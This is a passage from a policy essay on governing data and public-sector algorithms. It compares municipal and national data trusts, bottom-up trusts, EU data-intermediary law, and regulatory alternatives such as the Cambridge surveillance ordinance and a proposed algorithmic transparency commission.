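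This is a fair reading of the doctrine's purpose, but it gives judges a much vaguer test. A court would find it harder to decide whether a shopping company's use of purchase records has damaged equality than whether ships can still reach a harbour. Copying also makes some mistakes permanent. Illinois got its lake bed back, but a city that revokes a company's right to use data cannot be sure that every copy has been deleted, or undo what a model has learned from it.

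### How Huq's trust would work

Huq starts with cities and states partly because he expects gridlock in Congress and legal challenges to a national trust. Cities also answer directly to the people who generate the data, and deal with many of the resulting problems. A city can spend the money it raises on those people, while a national government might spend it elsewhere. He also thinks companies would lose too much by leaving New York, Chicago or Los Angeles, so rules made there might spread. But city trusts are vulnerable because a state legislature can often override a city, and companies that dislike a city's terms can lobby the state.

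The city or state would first pass a law declaring the public to be the beneficial owner of a class of data. The government would become the legal owner, no matter where companies stored the data. Huq would begin with location data from ride-hailing services, navigation apps and sensors in public places. He would later add data from home devices, online purchases and social networks. The trust might also have to include visitors' data, because it is hard to separate from residents' data.

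The law would then set the terms on which companies could use the data. A ride-hailing company, for example, might have to follow rules on pay and pricing that served aims beyond maximising its profits. It would pay the trust a share of its profits, at a rate Huq doesn't specify, and the trust would have to spend the money for residents' general benefit. The law could also forbid some uses, such as training facial recognition software on pictures from street cameras.

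Other terms would require companies to produce something useful to the public. A navigation app might have to certify that its routes reduced traffic and pollution, or a location service might have to help health authorities find clusters of infection. Huq would also require a social network to show that its algorithm did more than maximise engagement. Such terms would affect what an algorithm is designed to optimise, a choice Kasy would give to a jury. Under a data trust, the public's representatives would set the objective as a condition of access to data. This helps only if the company needs the data badly enough to agree.

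Government ownership of the data might also help a trust survive a challenge in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, a law that restricted who could use data about doctors' prescriptions. Huq thinks a government has more freedom to decide who may use its own data than to regulate the use of other people's. But judges may doubt that a city can become the owner of a company's records merely by saying so, in which case the trust would face the same objections as any other regulation.

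A trustee, perhaps the state's attorney general or a public advocate, would enforce the terms. This official could require a company to account for how it used the data, reclaim data from those who misused it, and ask a court for fines or an order to stop. In extreme cases, the trustee might seek to dissolve the company. Residents could also sue. Some state courts already let people enforce a public trust without showing a personal loss, which suits harms spread thinly over a whole city.

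Huq sees this continuing supervision as the main advantage of a data trust over ordinary rules. A city can already restrict what companies do with data, but it often has no one to check how the data is used afterwards. Many laws have the same problem because they lack a well-funded inspector, so the advantage depends on what the trustee can spend.

Amsterdam's Smart Check would have tested the other half of the design, the restraint on government. The system was trained on the city's own files, which are outside the classes of data Huq discusses. If a law had placed those files in trust, the city would have been both their manager and their user, and restraining it would have depended on the separate trustee and on residents' lawsuits. A court that reviewed the city's decision lightly would probably have accepted its explanation that it wanted fairer investigations, while one taking a hard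 look could have asked for the bias tests and for the city's reasons for searching for errors among all applicants when the Participation Council thought so few were fraudulent.

### Keeping the data away from officials

Huq proposes separating ownership of location data from custody, to address the concern that public ownership would help the police. Companies would continue to store the data, perhaps in pieces on servers in several countries, and officials would get no new way to look at it. The law could add limits like those that protect tax and social security records. Huq points out that the state already learns a great deal about people from their tax returns.

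The safeguard is a real advantage over a municipal database, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Barcelona and New York, two of the precedents Huq cites, require companies to hand over data. Huq's trustee must also monitor how companies and public bodies use the data, and one version of the proposal gives exclusive access to a local trustee, who would be a state official. Without any access, the trustee would have to rely on what companies report, but full access would give a state official the kind of access the safeguard is supposed to prevent. A sensible compromise might be to let the trustee inspect logs of who used the data and why, and require a court order to see the records themselves.

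### Whether judges should enforce it

The charge that judicial enforcement is undemocratic goes back to an 1892 dissent by Justice George Shiras. He could not see how a grant's size could make it invalid, and thought the legislature should decide how large a grant to make. Huffman (2015), in *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public*, says that environmental advocates since the 1960s have wanted a way around political compromise and established property rights, and that Sax offered them the public trust doctrine. Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia University, has written of a "democratic deficit".

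Huq replies that a democracy can contain institutions that do not always follow voters' wishes. Nobody thinks elected leaders should have unlimited power over the police, elections or speech regulation. He is right, but politicians could use unlimited power in those areas to keep themselves in office. The comparison works for a mayor who wants location data to track opponents, or who gives valuable data to a donor. It works much less well for a dispute over whether a navigation company should pay 2% or 4% of its profits, because that is an ordinary political choice and a duty to benefit the public gives a judge little help in making it.

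Huq's better reply to Shiras is that an elected body would create this trust and write its rules, whereas judges developed the older public trusts. Judges would only be holding the government to a law. This answers Shiras as long as the elected body can later change its mind. Yet Huq also values the trust because it would protect today's choice from politicians who win later elections. That protection is weak if the next council can repeal the trust, but a trust it can't repeal would bind voters who never chose it.

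Field's opinion suggests a way to limit the problem. He objected that the legislature of 1869 had given away its successors' power to decide about the harbour. By that reasoning, courts could stop a city from permanently signing away data and require it to give reasons for what it allows, while leaving fees and permitted uses to the current elected government. Huq's charge that the critics use bad logic does not settle the matter, but this narrower trust would withstand most of their objections.

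A government-run data trust would still need courts that behave predictably. Merrill, in *Lakefront and the Public Trust Doctrine Today*, compares current public trust litigation to a roulette wheel because he thinks success depends more on getting into federal court, and on how judges manage their caseloads, than on any criteria a lawyer could predict. When opponents of the Obama Presidential Center used the doctrine to try to protect a Chicago park, one federal court rejected their claim, and an appeals court then held that they had no standing to bring it in federal court. A state law could avoid some of this unpredictability by specifying who may sue and how closely judges should review the government's decisions.

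*The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) raises another objection to state-chartered trusts: lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they favour the side with more lawyers. It proposes letting dissatisfied members leave with their data instead. But leaving has the same weakness Kasy found in individual rights, because the trust loses only one record and the models keep making predictions about the person who left.

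### A national trust for training data

Chan and colleagues apply the idea to a different asset, the data that companies use to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. These models depend on what Chan and colleagues call the digital commons, which includes Wikipedia, online forums, scientific papers and free software. Companies earn money from it, and the public bears some of the costs. A person who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't need to visit the forum it came from, so the forum loses visitors and advertising. Artists and programmers may lose work to models that learned from them.

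There is now some evidence for the warning that people might stop contributing. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) report a measurable fall in the openness of online information as owners turn to blocking, licences and lawsuits. They say the most valuable content is the most likely to disappear from public view. This decline strengthens the case for supporting contributors, but it also leaves less for a public trust to collect unless the law gives the trust special powers.

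The trust would be national, in a country with a lot of AI development such as the United States or Britain. It would build its collection from several sources:

- material it copied from the open web, within copyright and privacy law
- work on sites that forbid copying, if the people who made it agreed
- user data held by companies such as Google and Meta
- ratings and sample answers from the workers whom companies pay to improve their models

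The trust could ask people to transfer their user data voluntarily, or the government could order the companies to hand it over. Chan and colleagues expect few people to bother volunteering theirs.

Commercial developers would negotiate a licence for the trust's data and promise to train on nothing else. To check this, the trust would hide pairs of inputs and answers in the data that a model trained on it should reproduce. It would also rerun parts of the training from saved copies of the model and make sure that the model on sale was the one it had examined. Chan and colleagues admit that they don't know whether any method of hiding the pairs would meet all their requirements. A law could make the licence compulsory for commercial training on web data, or the trust could offer a label like the Fair Trade mark to companies that joined voluntarily. Castro (2026) warns in *How Rules for Publicly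 Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* that restrictive rules on web data could send developers to other countries.

The trust would demand a percentage of the finished model's revenue in return for data. Chan and colleagues don't set the rate, but at 2%, a model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in $200 million. The money from an image model might go into a fund that gives grants to artists, much as Canada distributes a levy on cassettes and CDs to its musicians. As models took over more paid work, their revenue would rise and the fund would grow, so it could support people well beyond the arts.

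The licence could also require audits, by the developer and by outsiders, to check whether a model's output met a quality standard and whether its filters caught the worst output. The trust might require companies to offer access only through an online service with usage limits, so that nobody could flood the web with poor text. The audits concern the quality of public information, so they would help a welfare applicant only if the trust also set conditions on the use of models in official decisions, which Chan and colleagues do not propose.

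The trust would provide some public goods similar to those in Huq's plan. It would pay for data that makes models safer, such as human judgements of harmful answers, and publish it for everyone. Companies have little reason to pay for such data if their rivals can use it free. The trust would also give people one place to ask for their data to be removed from every licensed model, although the techniques for doing this are still developing.

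A board with members from different parts of society would run the trust. It would have a duty to act for the public and would report regularly to the legislature. Chan and colleagues leave most other details open, including what legislators could do about a bad report. They do consider that companies might lobby or bribe board members, and that a government might press the board to release private data for a model used by the intelligence services or to remove politically awkward facts from the training data. Their remedies include outside oversight, conflict-of-interest rules and independence like that of a central bank.

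The proposal would also let the trust keep part of the royalties, so that it does not depend on government money. But because the royalties are a share of model revenue, the board would have an incentive to favor higher sales, even when those sales come from the automation that the fund is supposed to make up for.

### Where the two trusts differ

| | Huq | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Residents' personal data, starting with location data | Web data, user data and human feedback for training large models |
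| Level of government | City or state | Nation |
| Trustee | The city or state as legal owner, with an official to enforce the terms | An independent board that reports to the legislature |
| Who stores the data | Companies | The trust |
| Powers | Limit uses, charge fees and require public goods | License data, collect royalties and require audits |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by the trustee or residents | Licence terms and technical checks, possibly backed by regulation |

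For anyone worried about the state, the most important difference is who holds the data. Huq takes care to keep data out of government hands, while Chan and colleagues would let a government order its citizens' data transferred into one national collection. They think unaccountable private control is far worse. But a company cannot arrest anyone, and a single store of emails and searches would attract the political pressure they describe. If the national trust kept to public web data and voluntary contributions, it would lose some bargaining power but avoid much of this danger.

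Residents also have more recourse under Huq's plan, because it lets them sue. Garrido-Merchán observes that members' say in a data trust depends on whether they can instruct the trustee or only leave. The right to sue matters because people covered by a government-run trust cannot easily leave, and they instruct it mainly by voting in elections about many other things.

### Proposals from 2026

Recent proposals have developed licensing and royalties more than Huq's plan for city data. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, calls for regulators to set up data trusts or collecting societies that would sell licences for one standard fee. Unlike Chan and colleagues' fund, these bodies would pay individual authors, perhaps according to Data Shapley values. An author's Shapley value is the average improvement in the model from adding that author's work to each possible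 group of other authors' work. Even 30 authors can form more than a billion groups, so a real scheme would have to estimate the values. Most authors could expect very small payments, because one person's data usually adds so little. A common fund can give larger grants to fewer people, but someone has to choose the recipients.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that companies can copy datasets governments already hold without paying, because nobody has registered or priced them. It proposes that states register and price this data, then sell licences. It also warns that a government which lets developers use citizens' works without payment may be taking property unfairly. The same objection could apply to copyrighted material in a compulsory national trust.

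The proposal most similar to the royalty fund is Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published in November. Any company that sold access to a model trained on public content would pay a percentage of its European Union revenue into a single fund. Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders, and a fixed share would go to libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. In exchange, creators could no longer opt out of training on content they had made publicly available, although they could still put it behind a paywall and sell licences.

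A levy on sales in Europe avoids the hardest parts of the national trust, because nobody has to collect the data or prove which data a company used. But a levy involves no licence, so there are no licence terms that could require an audit or limit use. A company would owe the same percentage whether its model wrote advertisements or ranked applicants for welfare.

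## The case for data trusts independent of government

Under Huq's plan, residents would get whichever trustee their city or state gave them. Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, think people should choose their own. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), they propose that people pool the rights they already have over their personal data and appoint professional trustees to use those rights for them.

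### What one person cannot do with data rights

Supporters of independent data trusts worry about harm that builds up slowly. Someone refused a mortgage may think the decision worth fighting in court. Few people would sue over an advertisement or news story that a company's software picked for them, but thousands of such choices, all based on past behaviour, can narrow what a person sees and does. Courts offer little help here because they deal with single decisions after the fact.

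Europe's GDPR does let people act earlier. They can have their data deleted or transferred in certain cases, and they can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. Few people use this right of access. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a 2018 study by Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten in which some large organisations said they had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years.

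Some advocates of independent data trusts doubt that owning their personal data would help people, because each owner would still have to deal with each company alone. They compare personal data to a river that runs past several properties, where each landowner may use the water but has to respect the neighbours upstream and downstream.

### How a bottom-up trust would work

One example is the supermarket loyalty card. Medical researchers want to know what people eat, but people don't report this reliably. Someone could join a trust whose charter allows medical research and forbids advertising. The trustee would then have the supermarket send the member's purchase records to approved researchers, and could ask for the records to be deleted if the supermarket broke the trust's terms. Because the trustee would act for all members at once, the supermarket would have a reason to negotiate.

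Members are both the settlors and the beneficiaries of this trust. The trustees owe them undivided loyalty, a stricter duty than the ordinary one to take reasonable care. Trustees may charge for their work, but they may not let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally and prudently.

Delacroix and Lawrence reject a rival proposal by the American law professor Jack Balkin to offer technology companies incentives to accept fiduciary duties towards their users. They argue that a company owes its shareholders as much profit as it can make from the data, so it cannot also be loyal to the people the data describe. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

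Advocates of independent trusts want many of them, with different charters. One might give data freely to researchers, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible. Members could switch trusts when their views changed. For this to work, founding a trust would have to be easy, the data would have to be secure, and companies would have to transfer or delete data on request. Companies now have a month to answer an access request, but trusts would need automated responses within milliseconds. The data could stay where it was while the trustee exercised members' rights over it, so a trust would not have to store any.

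The plan is weaker against automated decisions. Credit agencies can usually refuse to delete a file, and the right to move data does not apply to them, so trustees would have to rely mainly on the right to information about how the agencies use people's data. A welfare office would be even harder to influence, because the right to move data covers only processing based on consent or a contract, and the GDPR exempts much official work from the right to deletion.

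Trustees could still compare what members learned from access requests. Suppose a program like Smart Check wrongly flags 12% of honest applicants with children and 6% of those without. In a trust with 100 honest applicants of each kind, the trustee would expect 12 wrongful flags against 6. The standard error of that difference is about 4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 1,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. But if the trust mostly attracted people who had already been investigated, the comparison would be distorted, however large the trust was.

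### Who gains from the popularity of the term

Sean McDonald, who wrote an early explainer on data trusts with the Canadian technology critic Bianca Wylie, also wants trusts to serve the public and worries about who is promoting them. In *Reclaiming Data Trusts*, a 2019 essay on the Global Solutions Initiative's website, he argues that large, well-funded interests are shaping the debate to increase data sharing. The British government took up the term as part of a £1 billion push for AI, around the time a National Health Service trust faced a public backlash for giving patient data to Google's DeepMind. A sister company of Google then proposed a "civic data trust" for its development in Toronto, and consultants and software firms soon began selling data trusts as a product.

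McDonald argues that a trust is only a legal tool, which can be democratic or autocratic. Rich families have long used trusts to avoid tax. He also observed that projects pooling data for open-ended purposes were moving faster than projects in which a group used data to advance a cause. Independence from government is not enough, because a trust that companies designed to obtain more data could be fully independent of the state.

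### A trustee that wants the data itself

One objection to a government trustee is that government also uses algorithmic systems, so it would be supervising its own demand for data. Another is that people cannot leave a state as they can leave an independent trust, so residents who thought the trustee had served them badly could not move their data to another trustee.

Delacroix and Lawrence do not make this objection. They welcome public funding and would let a trust adopt default principles set by a government body. But their argument against Balkin applies readily to government-run trusts. A city under pressure to catch fraud has a conflict of interest when it decides, on behalf of welfare applicants, how the welfare office may use their data. Garrido-Merchán comes closer in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, where he argues that the state is a poor enforcer of data rights because it is also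 one of their main violators. Intelligence agencies, tax authorities and police all obtain data that people gave to someone else for another purpose. His argument is about state enforcement in general, though, and an independent trust also needs the state, because a legislature has to create the members' rights and a court has to enforce the trustee's duty.

The conflict of interest is worst when a government wants the data for its own decisions, as Amsterdam did, and much milder when a city sets terms for a ride-hailing company whose data it does not need. Huq's plan to leave the data with companies would make it harder for officials to see, but the city would still decide which uses to permit, including its own. A trustee with a fixed term and a protected budget would help.

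McDonald also notes that trustees find it harder to justify their decisions when they serve a broad group of beneficiaries. A city's trustee would serve both honest claimants who want fewer investigations and taxpayers who want less fraud. The trustee could defend almost any decision as loyal to one group or the other.

The right to leave a trust is less useful than it sounds, because a welfare applicant who switches trusts still has to show the welfare office her bank records to get the benefit. The objection to government-run trusts is a good reason not to let a government be the only judge of its own use of data, but choosing a different trustee does not let anyone refuse the government's demands for data.

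### Whether enough people would join

Supporters of a government-run trust reply that voluntary trusts may stay too small to bargain. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that average interest may be low, partly because many people do not know how much data companies collect about them. A trust that withdrew 1% of the records used for a simple estimate would increase the estimate's error by only about 0.5%, and one that withdrew 10% would increase it by about 5%. Patients with a rare disease could have more influence, since a single trust might represent most of them.

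Choice among trusts further weakens their bargaining power. If 20% of a platform's users were split evenly among ten trusts, each trust could withdraw only 2% of the records, and the company could deal with whichever asked for least. The trusts could bargain together, but members would then have less real choice between them.

The members may also differ from the people an algorithm affects. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts could strengthen only those who already know about data, who are the least vulnerable. Trustees would owe no loyalty to outsiders. They might get an insurer like the one in Kasy's example to pay members an excellent price for their medical records, which the insurer could then use against non-members. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that legislation has to limit what trusts may agree to. For genetic data, they suggest family trusts that would make a person's relatives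 beneficiaries too.

To reach more people, they consider a publicly funded default trust, similar to a pension scheme that enrols workers automatically, but urge great caution because it is paternalistic. People who made no choice would join a trust focused, for instance, on local needs, with regular reminders that they could switch and an easy way to opt out. A default trust would also bring back part of the objection to a government trustee, since a public authority would pick the trust for most people. Even so, it is probably the only version that would reach many welfare applicants.

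### Whether a trustee can hold the rights

Lawyers also disagree about whether such a trust is legally possible. In April 2019 the legal scholar Chris Reed and two law firms concluded, in a report for the Open Data Institute, that data cannot be property in the sense that trust law requires. English judges have said similar things. In a 2014 case about a database of subscribers, Lord Justice Floyd said that the law treats the physical medium that stores information, and the rights that information may give rise to, as property, but never the information itself.

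Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, so nobody needs to own the information. When a trustee looks after a bank account, for example, the trust holds a right to payment from the bank rather than cash. Similarly, the owner of a song's copyright can put it in trust even though anyone is able to copy the song. On this view, the rights that the GDPR gives people over their data are enough for a trust.

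This seems the better argument, although some rights, such as the right to vote, are too personal to put in trust. A Canadian court treated a dentist's licence in much the same way. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a 1999 English case between the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren, which shows that someone can hold a contract in trust even if it is not transferable. But Warren already had the contracts when the court declared him their trustee, whereas members of a data trust must first transfer their rights to someone else.

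Delacroix and Lawrence accept that this is an obstacle. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator for them, or to take the regulator or a company to court. It does not mention requests for access to personal data, or for its transfer or deletion. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that legislators would have to add these, and think a member state could probably do so without breaching EU law. Using a contract or a company instead of a trust would not avoid the problem, because someone other than the member would still be exercising the rights.

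Even then, the trustee's powers would be uneven. People have the strongest rights over data they provided themselves and weaker rights over data a company collected by tracking them. They have very little control over what a company inferred about them, such as a credit score, which is often what matters most in an automated decision.

### What European law allows

The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), which promotes the bottom-up model, told the EU during a consultation that trustees would make decisions about data on members' behalf. But that year the European Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE) said that intermediaries should not replace people, who must go on exercising their rights in their own name.

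The law that followed, the European Union's *Data Governance Act* (2022), is closer to the committee's view. It regulates data intermediaries, which are neutral brokers between those who have data and those who want to use it. An intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interest. This duty resembles a fiduciary's but consists largely of informing and advising people before they consent. The Act also covers data cooperatives, but according to its preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, GDPR rights are personal and people cannot waive them. This does not rule out a trustee, since a client who hires a lawyer keeps the right to sue, but it gives a trustee no powers.

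The Act separately covers data altruism, which is the voluntary sharing of data for purposes such as health research or better public services, with no payment beyond the cost of sharing it. Registered altruism organisations must be non-profit. They can collect donated data, but this gives them little influence over companies that already have the same people's records.

Few intermediaries have signed up under the Data Governance Act. SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services*, a page from a software vendor, puts the number at 27, compared with an expected 100 to 150. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, would merge the Act's provisions into the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft that member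 states' representatives considered in June, says strict rules have made it hard for intermediaries to earn enough to stay in business.

| | Data Governance Act | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | Compulsory regime | Voluntary registration, with an EU label |
| Other services they sell | Separate legal entity | Functionally separate unit, with small firms exempt |
| Duty to act in individuals' best interest | All intermediaries that serve individuals | Registered intermediaries that serve individuals |
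| Data altruism | National policies, a rulebook and a common consent form | None of these three |

An intermediary could therefore avoid the best-interest duty by not taking the label. The draft would also let governments fund intermediaries that are legally separate from them. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a similar arrangement, with public money but no public trustee.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the Omnibus would give more control to companies that hold data. EDRi objects to the lighter rules for intermediaries and to narrower public access to privately held data. The June draft would allow compulsory requests for company data under the Data Act only in public emergencies, so a government-run trust in Europe would need another legal basis to obtain such data routinely.

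A draft opinion by the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards on data intermediaries' neutrality and closer supervision. A joint draft from two other committees would add new rules on intermediaries and largely keep the GDPR's protections on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

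Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Negotiations will begin once Parliament has a position, which it expects to reach in February 2027. The member states would let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without consent, although people could object. A trustee could then no longer bargain by withholding consent. The trustee could still threaten a mass objection, but would need legal authority to object on members' behalf.

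The right of access is also at stake. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), published by netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also cites a study in which researchers at the European Trade Union Institute conclude that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. If legislators restrict access requests, independent trusts will lose one of the few tools they could use to investigate automated decisions.

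## The case for regulators, courts and elected bodies instead

Amsterdam's government used its own power to stop Smart Check, without needing a jury or a data trust. Defenders of ordinary regulation want governments to use that power earlier, before an algorithm goes into service.

### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation takes money and time and can lead to worse decisions, so its supporters need a good reason for it. One good reason would be that an institution coerces people, has a pervasive effect on their lives or draws them into a scheme of social cooperation. States do all of this, and citizens can fairly ask why they should accept it. Himmelreich argues that AI does none of these things by itself.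 A program is coercive only where a court or public authority was coercive already, and its pervasive effects come from the social structures around it. He therefore concludes that the call to democratise AI rests on weak grounds.

He also considers it redundant because existing institutions already govern the authorities that use AI. He argues that voters need to control the institutions that make coarse-grained decisions, such as setting performance standards, but that experts can make fine-grained ones, such as choosing which data a model should learn from.

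Himmelreich also objects that, in practice, participation favours people with spare time, money and connections, which the victims of an unfair system often lack. He thinks it also makes people overlook other moral problems, and that democracy is a poor remedy for injustice. A majority could, for example, vote for a fraud score that treats a minority badly. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

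Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reply that AI does coerce, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so much that nobody can opt out. This is a very broad use of "coerce". People cannot opt out of the banking system either, and few of them want a jury for every decision about it. But the dispute hardly matters for a welfare algorithm, because Himmelreich accepts that public authorities coerce, so the important question is whether the existing institutions are good enough.

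Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that laws are not enough, because they leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, would not mean that voters had agreed to let companies replace their translators with AI. Smart Check supports this point. Its definition of fairness looked like a technical detail, but it determined how the burden of wrongful investigations would fall on different groups. Himmelreich's argument is weakest here. Still, the gap in the law shows only that someone accountable should have made the choice, and Amsterdam's elected council could have done so.

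The cost objection is weaker against juries than against the broader schemes Himmelreich has in mind, because a jury needs only about 20 people and organisers can pay them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that cities should weigh the cost of participation against the consequences of a harmful system, including lost trust and later repairs. Wielinga and Buijsman also favour payment, but concede that many people on unemployment benefits cannot work and may be unable to do this work either.

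Wielinga and Buijsman also defend participation by arguing that people care about being heard, whatever the result. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which explaining how an algorithm divided up goods did not make people think it fairer. Letting groups discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. As Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, the groups may have found that the division was already a good one. The finding is also a better argument for giving each applicant a hearing than for a jury, because a jury of 20 would still leave thousands of applicants unheard.

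Some supporters of participation accept part of Himmelreich's case. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, concedes that democratic institutions and laws should settle some questions, and that coercive law enforcement needs a stronger form of legitimacy than participation can give.

### Green's two stages

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has designed a procedure for agencies that want to use an algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world that rely on a person to catch a program's mistakes. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably, since they often distrust accurate predictions and trust flawed ones. Green argues that these policies make matters worse, because they make bad systems seem safe and shift the blame to front-line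 staff. Amsterdam had a policy of this kind, which required three employees to review a flagged case before a decision was made.

He would make the agency justify a high-stakes algorithm before adopting it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report showing that the proposed use does not cross a red line, such as a violation of fundamental rights that greater accuracy could not fix. The report then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm must have good results in tests of accuracy and fairness, a valid measure of the outcome it predicts, and code and training data that outsiders can examine.

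| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If staff are going to use the algorithm's advice, the agency has to test how people make decisions with it, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with the staff themselves. It could adopt the algorithm only if staff made better decisions with it and were able to oversee it. Once the algorithm was in use, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it, for example by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group than another.

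Smart Check would have failed on the journalists' account, because it picked cases no better than caseworkers did, but it might have passed on the city's. Someone would still have had to decide which account to believe, which is the purpose of Green's second stage. The agency publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. For American state and federal agencies, Green suggests the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency has done this. For cities, he points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

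### The Cambridge ordinance in practice

The ACLU of Massachusetts, which worked on the Cambridge surveillance ordinance, describes its terms in *Cambridge passes law requiring community control*. City departments may not fund, acquire or use surveillance technology without the City Council's express approval. To get approval, a department must report on the technology's cost, capabilities and intended uses, and on how the department will prevent harm to civil rights. The city publishes the report before councillors discuss it. A new use of an existing tool needs new approval, and departments must keep reporting on the tools they use. The ordinance covers predictive policing software as well as cameras.

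Approval has been fairly easy to get. In early 2025, more than 40 people came to City Hall to oppose three police requests, according to BINJ's *In Trump Era, Even Progressive Cambridge Picks Surveillance Over Civil Liberties* (2025). The council still approved two, for licence plate readers and phone-hacking tools, and sent the third, for drones, to a committee. The city's lawyers then said that the council could not withdraw an approval once given. The ACLU replied that the drafters had explicitly intended the council to have that power.

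By October councillors had changed their minds about the plate readers. They voted unanimously to suspend them over concerns that the supplier, Flock Safety, had shared data with federal law enforcement, as Josephy and Shugart (2025) reported in the *Harvard Crimson*. The city removed 16 cameras. A month later Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge, and the city ended the contract, according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025).

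In May 2026 the Cambridge council voted five to two, with two members voting "present", to end ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to possible gunshots. Its false positive rate in the city was 65%, according to police figures. The city manager, Yi-An Huang, argued that the system helped officers respond faster and did not always need to be accurate to be effective. Councillors were weighing false alarms against slower responses to real shootings, which is much like choosing the threshold for a fraud score. The acting police commissioner cited two shootings in the system's favour, but the local newspaper Cambridge Day found that one had occurred outside the microphones' range and that a patrol had heard the other directly.

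The council had to vote again two weeks later because the chair of its public safety committee said the first order had not correctly invoked the ordinance. One opponent still called the order unlawful, according to Cambridge Day (2026).

The ordinance may not have caused these reversals. Distrust of the federal government was a major factor, and more than a dozen Massachusetts municipalities have switched off Flock cameras or ended their contracts (Northeastern University, *Amid community pushback, law enforcement defends Flock cameras*). New Bedford is a better example of what the ordinance adds. In August 2026 its council voted unanimously to ask that 20 Flock cameras be removed or covered, after a police review found that an officer had allegedly used them to track her ex-girlfriend (GBH, *Flock cameras may not be worth the civil liberties trade off*, 2026). The vote was only a request,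 and the council would have to pass an ordinance to ban the cameras (GBH, *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down*, 2026).

Cambridge also considered a simpler way to control data than a data trust. During the ShotSpotter debate, one councillor proposed keeping the system but rewriting the contract to limit what the company could do with residents' data. The motion failed by five votes to four, but it shows that a city can set terms for data without owning it. Making a company keep to those terms is harder, as the two extra Flock cameras showed. Huq wants a permanent trustee to enforce them, with courts enforcing a public trust, but a regulator could also do the trustee's job.

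### Bunnell's permanent agency

Noah Bunnell, in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (2021), proposes an independent Algorithmic Transparency Commission for each state or city. He describes failures that lasted a long time or affected many people before anyone corrected them. In Colorado, more than 900 mistakes in a benefits program led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions on medical cover, food stamps and welfare. Michigan's program improperly cut off food assistance to more than 19,000 people under a policy on outstanding felony warrants. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the state had to give people notice and a fair hearing before cutting off their assistance.

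In 2017, New York City's council passed a law that led to a temporary task force on the city's automated decision systems. The task force could not obtain some basic information about those systems and spent much of its time arguing over what counted as one. A citizen jury would start with the same problems and have only a few days to solve them.

Bunnell's commission could make rules, audit systems, issue subpoenas and bring enforcement proceedings. It would also set minimum protections for people harmed by an algorithmic decision. It is modeled on state ethics commissions such as New York's, which had jurisdiction over more than 250,000 officials and employees and could compel witnesses to appear and produce documents. Courts often let software companies keep trade secrets even when a public agency uses their product. Bunnell thinks the new commission could make algorithms more transparent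 while still protecting what is legitimately confidential.

Bunnell prefers an agency to detailed legislation because legislators lack the time and expertise to keep watch on every system, and because one set of rules would burden low-risk programs unnecessarily. But a regulator with very broad discretion is open to capture, where the organisations it regulates come to influence or control its decisions. He therefore suggests that legislators themselves define which systems the commission covers. This would also avoid the argument that took up so much of the New York task force's time.

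### What these bodies have that a jury lacks

| | Elected council | Independent agency | Court | Citizen jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
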